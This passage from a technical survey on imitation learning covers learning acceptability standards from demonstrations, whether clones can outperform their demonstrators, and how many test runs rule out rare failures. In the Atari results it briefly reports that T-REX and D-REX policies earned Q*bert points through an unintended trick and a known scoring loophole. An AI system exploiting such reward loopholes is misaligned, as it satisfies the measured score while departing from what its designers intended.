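A simple alternative is majority voting, which keeps every standard that fits the demonstrations so far and gives the answer that most of them accept. When questions have several right answers, it can make up to |R| − 1 mistakes, because standards that accept a wrong answer may also accept the demonstrated one, so they aren't eliminated. It would work well if each question had only one right answer, since every mistake would eliminate at least half of the candidates.

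The algorithm of Joshi and colleagues adds one step to the vote. The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right.

1. Give every candidate standard a weight of 1.
2. When a question arrives, add up the weights of the standards that accept each possible answer, and give the answer with the largest total.
3. Observe the demonstrator's answer, and delete every standard that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of every remaining standard that rejects the learner's answer.

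The following example has four standards and three questions, and each question can be answered a or b. Standard 1 is the true standard, and under it only b is acceptable. Under the other three, a is always acceptable, and b is acceptable on all but one question: the first for standard 4, the second for standard 3 and the third for standard 2. The demonstrator always answers b, and the learner answers a if there is a tie.

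| Question | Weights of standards 1 to 4 | Support for a | Support for b | Learner's answer | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | a (wrong) | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Second | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | b | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Third | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | b | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Without the doubling, the second and third questions would also be ties, and the learner would get all three wrong.

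In general, the algorithm makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. To see why, let A be the total weight of the standards that accept the demonstrated answer but reject the learner's, and let B be the total weight of those that accept the learner's but reject the demonstrated one. The learner gave the answer with the most support, so B is at least as large as A. Doubling adds A to the total weight and deletion removes at least B, so the total never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true standard is never deleted, because the demonstrator is always right, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes, therefore,

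$$2^M \le |R|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 |R|.$$

With a million candidate standards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers or how many acceptable answers each one has. To get a policy for new questions, Joshi and colleagues run the algorithm once through m demonstrations, save the policy at every step, and pick one of the saved policies at random for each new question. The chance of a wrong answer is then of order log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of candidate standards.

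This has the same form as the guarantee for log loss with a deterministic demonstrator, with |R| in place of |Π|. If the standard is a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the bound allows 32 million mistakes. If representing the demonstrator takes a network of the same size, the new guarantee needs about as much data as the old one. It needs much less only if the standard is simpler than the demonstrator.

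### Demonstrations that break the standard

A single lapse in the demonstrations can make the algorithm fail. If the candidate standards for the driver who runs one red light in a thousand are "stop" and "stop or go", the one violation permanently eliminates "stop". Stopping and going then have equal support, because the remaining standard allows both.

For imperfect demonstrators, Joshi and colleagues use gentler updates that multiply a weight by 1 − γ where the first version deletes it, and by 1 + γ where the first version doubles it. With γ = 0.5, the violation halves the weight of "stop". Stopping then has a support of 1.5 and going has 1, so the learner stops at every light. It outdoes the driver here because someone put the strict standard on the list and every standard on the list allows stopping. The theorem itself guarantees only that the learner scores nearly as well as the demonstrator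 on average, with a shortfall of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|R|}{m}} + \frac{\log|R|}{m}$$

where Δ measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score. Mistakes in the demonstrations also make learning slower. If Δ is large, halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many if the demonstrator is always right.

A learner can avoid this slowdown by giving more than one answer. In programming tests, for example, a model often submits several programs and passes if any of them works. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a question that has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, a learner that gives one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify, with 95% confidence,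 which answer the demonstrator favours. If the demonstrator is right 51% of the time, it needs about 6,800. A learner that gives both answers needs no demonstrations, because one of them is always right.

Their general result covers any demonstrator, however bad. To come within ε of the demonstrator's average score with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that gives one answer may need a number of demonstrations of order

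$$\frac{\log|R| + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

whereas with k answers, for any k of at least 2, it needs only

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\log|R|}{\log k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Their algorithm keeps every standard on the list and adjusts its weight. For standards that accept or reject an answer, it multiplies the weight by 1 + k/4 when only the demonstrator's answer was acceptable, and by 3/4 when only the learner's answers included an acceptable one. The improvement from ε² to ε still holds if a single policy must do well under every standard on the list at once, but the division by log k can disappear when the required accuracy is high.

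The comparison favours the learner because it sets the best of the learner's k answers against the demonstrator's single answer. Someone or something still has to pick out the best answer. A test suite can do that for programs, but a user who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gains nothing from receiving both. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an imperfect checker for later work.

### When the true standard is missing from the list

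These guarantees all assume that the true standard is one of the candidates. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) extends the results for correct demonstrations to infinite classes of standards, and also examines what happens if the true standard isn't in the class. It uses an example with one question, three answers and three candidate standards, each of which accepts a different pair of answers. The demonstrator chooses among the three answers uniformly at random.

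Any learner choosing among three answers must give one of them at least a third of the time. Suppose that answer, labelled 1, is right only when the demonstrator gives it, and is then the only right answer. The learner is then wrong at least four times in nine on average. The candidate "2 or 3" correctly describes the acceptable answers two times in three, so it fails only three times in nine. More recordings cannot close this gap of one in nine, because they would look the same if answer 2 or answer 3 had this property instead.

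The learner can do much better with either of two kinds of feedback that behavioural cloning does not provide. If it finds out after each attempt whether its own answer was wrong, its excess mistakes grow only a little faster than the square root of the number of attempts. If it sees the whole set of acceptable answers each time, it makes fewer than two excess mistakes in total on average, no matter how many attempts it makes.

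Pour and colleagues also criticise scoring learners against the candidate standard that accepts the most demonstrations, a method they attribute to Joshi and colleagues. A standard that accepts nearly everything would rank high by that measure, although satisfying it means very little.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

In some tasks the standard is clearly simpler than the policy. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every point. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that many tasks for language models are similar, and that this explains a puzzle about how developers train the models.

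Language models can be trained on comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers. One method adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answers more likely. A second method first trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well. The second method usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons and so can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum.

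They propose that the reward model is easier to learn because it is a simpler function, even if its network is just as large. The second stage of training then has to consider only policies that are best according to some simple checker, a much smaller set than all the policies the network can represent.

To test this, they trained models to summarise text, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both methods. In the roundabout method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the results and preferred the roundabout method by about 10 to 12 percentage points, a gap that stayed roughly constant as the amount of comparison data changed. Nearly tripling the number of practice texts made almost no difference, so extra practice doesn't seem to explain the gap. Reward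 models much smaller than the language model were about as good at picking out the best summaries as reward models of its size, which suggests that checking a summary is simpler than writing one.

Two further experiments used tasks in which checking a summary is no easier than writing one. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and the advantage of the roundabout method shrank to about 1 percentage point. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a particular person's summary appear in the model's, in the same order. A perfect checker for this score needs a copy of the person's summary, and anything that has the copy can reproduce it. The roundabout method had no advantage here. Learning a checker helped only when a summary could be good without resembling that person's, which is relevant to imitation because log loss, much like ROUGE-L, rewards a model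 for repeating what one person wrote.

These experiments support the explanation but don't settle it. Two-word summaries, for instance, may leave less room for improvement. The training data also contained more information than demonstrations do, since each comparison identifies a worse answer as well as a better one. Developers can create comparisons from demonstrations by treating the demonstrator's answer as better than the model's, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one version of this method makes the same updates, on average, as ordinary fine-tuning. A separate judge may be necessary. Cai and colleagues' judge, which learned from expert answers alone, produced better mathematical reasoning than fine-tuning did.

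### Methods that can run on real models

The weighting algorithm can't run as written on anything like a language model. It stores a weight for every standard, and even a small network has far too many possible settings for that. It also has to find the best-supported of all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. Chakraborty and Ma's method has the same difficulty. Joshi and colleagues hope for workable approximations, but they leave open which class of standards to use, since pretraining produces a policy rather than a list of standards.

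Dhanakshirur and colleagues propose something much cheaper. They keep log loss and add a penalty for spreading probability over many answers. For each token y of the demonstration, the loss becomes

$$-\log \pi(y) + \lambda H(\pi)$$

where π(y) is the probability the model gave to that token. H is the entropy of its prediction, which is zero if the model is certain and larger the more it spreads its probability. Log loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated answer, so it is indifferent to whether the rest goes to other right answers or to wrong ones. In their three-answer example, the policy that is wrong a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.90 and the coin-tosser has 0.69, so any λ above about 1.1 makes training choose the coin-tosser.

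Models were fine-tuned on one worked solution per problem, then tested on whether their own solutions to new problems were right. The table gives the percentage solved with the best λ tried.

| Task | Parameters | Log loss alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 58.2 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 1.5 billion | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 7 billion | 42.0 | 47.2 |

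The best λ varies by task. On the Python problems it was 1, and at 6 nearly all the improvement had gone, while on school maths the results were still rising at 8, the largest value tried. When the researchers trained on final answers without the working, which leaves only one correct output, most of the benefit disappeared, as their explanation predicts. Their theorem is less convincing than the experiments because it assumes that the demonstrator's policy gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, and language models never give any answer zero probability.

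The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator is always right. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the penalty shifts the policy towards whatever the demonstrator does most often. With a λ of 1, the driver who runs one red light in a thousand produces a policy that runs about one in 10,000, but a driver who breaks the speed limit on 90% of journeys produces a policy that breaks it on about 98%.

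## Whether an imitator can outperform its demonstrator

A clone trained with an entropy penalty can run fewer red lights than the driver it learned from, because the penalty stops it from copying the driver exactly. Plain log loss is meant to produce an exact copy, which provably cannot outperform the driver. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that imitators are not generally meant to outperform the expert.

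### The averaging theorem

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a model that learns from the answers of k experts. Each question in the training data goes to one expert, picked at random with equal probability. Log loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. The model's average reward R is then the average of the experts' rewards:

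$$R(\text{clone}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

A clone of three experts who score 50, 60 and 90 scores about 67, the average of their scores. It beats the two weaker experts but can't beat the best one, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. This limit holds for every reward and every choice of test questions.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a learner that can represent any policy. It also assumes that every question has some chance of appearing in the training data, that every expert is equally likely to answer it, and that the clone samples its answers from the probabilities it has learned. Several methods for outperforming the demonstrators drop one of these assumptions, and others use information that the recordings lack.

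### The clean-up effect

A learner that can't represent every detail of a demonstrator's behaviour may lose the mistakes first. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues built an early example, the flight-simulator clones described in *Learning to Fly* (1992). According to Bain and Sammut, each pilot got a separate clone because people fly the same plan in different ways. For example, a pilot can hold a steady altitude with the throttle or with frequent small movements of the elevator.

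A decision tree with enough branches can reproduce almost every movement in a log, including a jerk of the stick after the pilot's attention wandered. Pruning removes branches that rest on few examples or don't improve the tree's accuracy, which eliminates most of the erratic actions but keeps the pilot's regular habits. Bain and Sammut call the result a "clean-up effect", which Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had also found in a 1990 study. Their evidence is that the pruned rules flew very smoothly, which doesn't quite show that they flew better than the pilots.

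The clean-up relied on closed-loop tests as well as the recordings. To decide how much to prune, the researchers pruned a little more each time, flew the new rules in the simulator, and stopped when the rules could no longer control the plane.

*Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning* (Freitas, Camacho and Silva, 2023) compared clones directly with their demonstrators. The researchers asked 25 amateurs, from first-time flyers to simulator enthusiasts, to perform three manoeuvres, and collected roughly 160 attempts at each. They used formulas to score the errors in every attempt, such as a drift in heading or a loop that wasn't round, then trained neural networks on all the attempts or on only the best 90%, 75% or 60%.

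The Split-S is a manoeuvre in which the plane half rolls onto its back and then flies a half loop downwards. The network trained on the best 90% of attempts flew it five times, and four of those flights would have ranked in the top quarter of the human attempts. Stricter selection had drawbacks. On another manoeuvre, the network trained on the best 60% of attempts flew well but didn't begin until the plane reached nearly 200 knots, although 140 was enough.

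Freitas and colleagues also call this the clean-up effect, but their formulas produced part of it. Those formulas relied on someone's judgement of what a good Split-S looks like, and the researchers then used the same formulas to score the clones. The test was also small, with only five flights per network.

### Taking the likeliest action

Engineers can also change how the clone chooses actions without changing its training. One way is to adjust the temperature, a setting used in language models. At a temperature of 1, the model picks actions with the probabilities it has learned. In the usual form, a temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As τ approaches zero, the chance that the model takes the most likely action approaches 1.

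Take two chess players in a position with one right move. An erratic player finds it 70% of the time and plays each of three wrong moves 10% of the time. A consistent player finds it 40% of the time and plays the same wrong move the other 60%. With a perfect clone of each, the chance of the right move is:

| Temperature | Clone of the erratic player | Clone of the consistent player |
|---|---|---|
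| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 16% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes one clone perfect and the other always wrong. The recordings show which move each player favoured but not whether it was right, so an engineer with only the recordings can't tell which will happen. The entropy penalty carries the same risk.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature outperforms every expert if and only if it would do so by always giving its most likely answer. This condition holds for a single expert who is right except when answering at random. With several experts, choosing the most likely answer amounts to taking a vote. The condition also holds for a group whose members each know one subject and guess at random on the others, as long as the test covers at least two of the subjects.

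They tested this on chess, using about a billion human games from the website Lichess. Their models had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without a board or the rules. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

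At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. For the 1000 model, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. It therefore probably improved mostly by avoiding blunders at important moments rather than by usually finding the best move.

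Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player with random errors added. Weak players make many different errors, so any one error gets too few votes to win. Stronger players may tend to share the errors they still make. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves varied less in the data with higher rating limits. This fits the explanation, but those positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and varied moves aren't necessarily independent errors.

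The researchers say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. The method can also remove actions that the task needs. For example, the robot clone that pulled a drawer handle with probability 0.1 at each step would wait forever at a temperature near zero.

### Demonstrators who know different things

The averaging theorem assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people write more about what they know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that this tendency alone can let a clone beat all its demonstrators, even at a temperature of 1.

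Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each specialist writes 80% of the training texts in their own field, the clone scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If each writes half the texts in both fields, the clone scores 60%, as the theorem predicts. If each writes only 20% of the texts in their own field, it scores 42%.

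For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the clone can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where r is an expert's average reward on question x and g is the expert's share of the training answers to it. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who answers it. The condition isn't sufficient, since a clone of two experts can't beat one who is better at everything.

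The experiments used invented facts about fictional people and places, written out by simulated experts. In one, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A small language model trained on their texts got over 80% right at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. The vote works even though most experts are wrong about any given fact, because about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. If the 80 shared a misconception, it would win the vote. When the experts specialised and wrote mostly about their own subjects, models came close to perfect accuracy even if each expert knew only 10%, or even 1%, of the facts, provided there were enough experts.

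Another experiment used questions that none of the experts could answer. Each question combined two facts from different specialists. For example, one might know where a novelist was born and another which language people speak there. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly. The model had been trained on 80,000 examples that combined facts within a single specialism, and its accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples.

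This goes further than the chess result because the model answers questions that no single demonstrator can answer. The training is still ordinary cloning, without rewards or rankings. It requires a varied group of demonstrators who either make independent errors or keep to what they know, and a company that trains on other people's text can't easily check whether either is true.

### Using what is known about the goal

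None of this helps when the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time. The learner then needs information about what would be better. Feature matching doesn't supply that information, since it only reproduces the demonstrator's average reward.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, add one kind of information, which is whether more of each feature is good or bad. They define the features so that more is always better, and treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy ψ, and an opponent then chooses the weights w that make the learner look worst next to the demonstrator:

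$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big]$$

Here μ(ψ) and μ_E are the average features of the learner and the demonstrator. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The value v* is never below zero, so the learner's best policy is at least as good as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. v* is above zero if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. For example, if the demonstrator averages 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for keeping clear of other cars, a policy with 0.7 and 0.8 earns at least 0.1 more under any permitted weights.

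If nobody knows whether speed is good, the engineers can enter both speed and minus speed as features, which allows for the possibility that faster driving lowers the reward. When every feature appears in both versions, v* is zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

To play the game, the algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. At the end it picks one of these policies at random for each run. Syed and Schapire tried it in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road:

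| Demonstrator | Learner | Speed | Collisions per second | Departures from the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, careless | Feature matching | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast, careless | Game | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash | Feature matching | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Slow, tries to crash | Game | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game | medium | 0 | 0 |

In each case, feature matching reproduced the demonstrator's figures. The game learner improved on both demonstrators. But its results with the worst demonstrator were the same as with none, so its information about good driving in that case came from the signs of the features. The fast demonstrator made it less safe. Speed might have been all that counted, so the learner had to stay fast to be sure of doing no worse than the demonstrator, even though this caused some collisions.

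### Ranked demonstrations

Rankings can show which way improvement lies without a list of features. If three recordings of a walking robot cover one, two and three metres, and someone ranks them in that order, a learner may work out that distance is what counts and try for ten. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. A network gives a reward to every moment of a run, and training adjusts it until higher-ranked runs have higher totals. If runs i and j have totals R_i and R_j, the network's probability that j ranks above i is

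$$P(j \text{ above } i) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

For example, totals of 3 and 1 give 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise this reward.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 runs by partly trained programs and ranked them by their true scores, which they hid from the learner. The cloning method in this table had only the images and had to infer the actions:

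| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and failed completely in the eighth, Hero. When paid workers ranked the runs from videos, they ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When it learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by score, it beat the best novice in three of five games.

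The policy earned its Q*bert score by repeatedly luring an enemy into jumping off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. This is fine if only points matter, but a policy that only copied the demonstrations would never have done it.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which doesn't need a person to rank demonstrations. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones. It ranks the runs from least to most random, assuming that more randomness means worse performance, and then proceeds like T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Q*bert it used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

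Random actions disrupt whatever a demonstrator does regularly, so noise can be used to identify regular behaviour. A rare lapse, such as running a red light, becomes more common with noise, so the learned reward function should penalise it. But a driver who usually speeds will speed less often with noise, so the function may well reward speeding. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for demonstrators of mixed skill, also warns that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks.

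Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. If reinforcement learning finds a policy as good as the best possible one, the demonstrator's total must be more than 2e/(1 − γ) below the best possible total, where e is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation and γ discounts later steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the best possible total is at most 100. An error of 0.01 then requires a demonstrator more than 2 points below the best, and with an error of 0.5 the guarantee can't apply to any demonstrator. Worse demonstrators are easier to beat, but the learned reward has to be accurate even in situations that no demonstration reached.

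### Beating every demonstration at once

Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, try to outdo each demonstration rather than the average. They start from a list of quantities to minimise, such as time and effort. A run that is no worse than a demonstration on every quantity is at least as good by the demonstrator's own standard, however the demonstrator weighs the quantities, and even if the weights differ between demonstrations.

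Usually no single run can do this for every demonstration, so the method minimises how far it falls short, called the subdominance. For cost k, with f_k the learner's cost and f̃_k the demonstration's, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k - \tilde{f}_k) + \beta_k\big)$$

where β is the margin the learner aims to win by and α sets how much each unit counts. Let both be 1 and let the learner's run take 4 seconds and 3 units of effort. A demonstration with 5 seconds and 4 units adds nothing to the total, because the learner already wins by the full margin on both. One with 4.5 seconds and 2 units adds 0.5 for time and 2 for effort. A terrible demonstration with 20 seconds and 15 units also adds nothing, so it has no influence, whereas a method that matches averages would become slower and clumsier because of it.

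Ziebart and colleagues tested this on moving a computer cursor to a target, using recordings of 20 people who each did 300 tasks. The learner's movements were at least as good as an unseen human movement on all six costs in 78% of cases. A standard method for inferring costs reached 50%, or at best 72% when the researchers removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data. Ziebart's method requires a model of how the cursor responds and a list of the costs that matter. Like the other feature-based methods, it can't improve anything that isn't on the list.

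*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) applies the same measure to acceptability. It uses the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for behaviour that is good enough, and aims for runs that the demonstrator would accept, without knowing the demonstrator's exact standard. If a demonstration was acceptable and the standard depends only on the listed costs, a run that is no worse on any of them must be acceptable too. The argument fails if a lapse made the demonstration unacceptable, unless the learner also matches or beats an acceptable demonstration on every cost.

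Other methods get their extra information from practice. The shirt-folding robot improved on its demonstrations because people labelled its attempts as successes or failures. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) instead rewards the learner for exploring unfamiliar situations, and acknowledges that this beats the expert partly because seeking novelty tends to coincide with earning the true reward in its tasks. Seeking out unfamiliar situations would probably not make a self-driving car drive better.

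### Demonstrators who use AI

Another possibility is to improve the demonstrator. In an Arbital essay on apprenticeship learning, Christiano doubts that imitation is limited to human level, because demonstrators can use AI systems. A system that imitates a person using a capable AI assistant could far outperform a person working alone.

This doesn't conflict with the averaging theorem, because the clone is still no better than its demonstrator, which is now a person and a machine together. The new clone could then assist in the next round of demonstrations. Suppose a person and their clone each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If the person takes the majority answer from three copies of the clone, and the copies make independent errors, 78% of the answers are right. Training a new clone on those answers and repeating the process gives 88%, then 96%.

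Copies of one clone are unlikely to make independent errors, though. If they all get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 70% of the time in every round. Better demonstrations would then have to come from a better way of working, such as dividing a problem into parts or checking each step. The experiment by Abreu and colleagues suggests that this can help. Their model, trained on fictional facts, answered many more combined questions when it wrote out the intermediate fact. But if the person misses a mistake by the assistant, it goes into the next set of demonstrations, and the next clone learns it as part of the task. Christiano suspects that imitation of this kind could make full use of whatever AI systems can do, but calls this "a big open question".

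## From good average performance to rare and serious failures

A clone that answers 96% of questions correctly gets 40 of every 1,000 wrong, and the percentage doesn't show whether those 40 concern film titles or drug doses. A robot with a 1% failure rate fails about ten times in 1,000 runs, and whether that is a good record depends on whether the failures are dropped carrots or collisions. The last step in the argument for trusting a clone infers acceptable conduct from a good average score, and that inference fails if the clone's few mistakes occur where mistakes do the most harm.

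### What an average leaves out

Suppose one journey in 1,000 includes an emergency, and a driver scores 90 points on every journey. A clone that scores 90.1 on ordinary journeys and 0 on those with an emergency averages 90.01, slightly more than the driver, despite failing in every emergency.

Log loss does little to prevent this. Suppose a child runs into the road once in every 100,000 recorded decisions, and the driver always brakes. A clone that brakes only half the time has a loss of 0.69 on those decisions, which adds 0.000007 to its average loss. Raising the probability it gives to the driver's ordinary steering from 0.98 to 0.981 lowers its average loss by about 0.001, roughly 150 times as much. A large enough network can learn both, but an engineer who chooses between two clones by their loss will pick the one with the better steering. Testing on held-back recordings is unlikely to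 expose the fault, because a test set of 100,000 decisions contains about one case of a child running into the road.

### How many clean runs a failure rate requires

Engineers can also let the clone act and count its failures. If it fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

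$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

*REIN* (2026) uses the exact formula for the reverse problem of estimating how likely a language model is to solve a question it has failed every time so far. The approximation is already close at 64 attempts.

| Runs without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
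| 64 | 4.57% | 4.69% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Robot researchers often run 20 or 50 trials per task, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of several per cent. The survey *Physical AI* calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of only 83.2% on the true success rate. It uses a stricter convention that leaves 2.5% on each side of the interval; the formula above would give 86%. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy.

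Newer methods can give slightly tighter bounds from the same number of trials. One adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the bound, to compensate for successes coming only in whole numbers. For a diffusion policy that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, Gao and colleagues report that this method gives a lower bound of 64.1%, though the exact figure depends on the random draw. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims for tight confidence intervals on a policy's average score over a range of real environments, where each score lies between 0 and 1. Bounding the average doesn't bound the rate of serious failures, because a robot that drops a cup and one that breaks someone's wrist can both score 0.

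The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the runs that will follow. Gao and colleagues point out that trials with the same operator or set-up may have correlated outcomes, and that changing the control rate, or how much history the policy receives, changes the system under test. Strictly, engineers must also restart the count of test runs whenever they retrain the network.

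### Fatal crashes

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 RAND report. In 2013, US road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the report's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

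A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires covering 275 million miles without a death. To have an even chance, a car would need a death rate less than a quarter of the human rate. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

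Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. Its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether its cars would have passed the test for deaths. They show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had on the same streets, which works out at about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Even allowing for chance, and treating the human figure as exact, the true rate is very probably below a seventh of the human one. The reduction for crashes with any injury is 82%, but it varies a great deal with the type of crash:

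| Crashes with an injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |

These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also provides some independent evidence. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

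The human benchmark is an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The company doesn't treat its crash record as proof that the cars are safe enough. It judges that separately before releasing new software. Analysts note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The crash record also comes from a complete system whose training includes reinforcement learning and a critic, so it is a poor guide to how a model trained only by behavioural cloning would drive.

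The RAND calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Phil Koopman, in the 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called it dated because later work has explored the limits of such calculations. Another contributor argued that nobody would build a car without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much crash-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. For a clone, engineers need another source for that earlier confidence, because the theoretical bounds on average performance are too loose to be informative for an ordinary network.

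### Learners that ask for help

If testing can't rule out rare failures in a reasonable time, a learner might instead detect situations its recordings don't cover. The simplest version of this approach is the "knows what it knows" framework, in which the learner requests help whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree.

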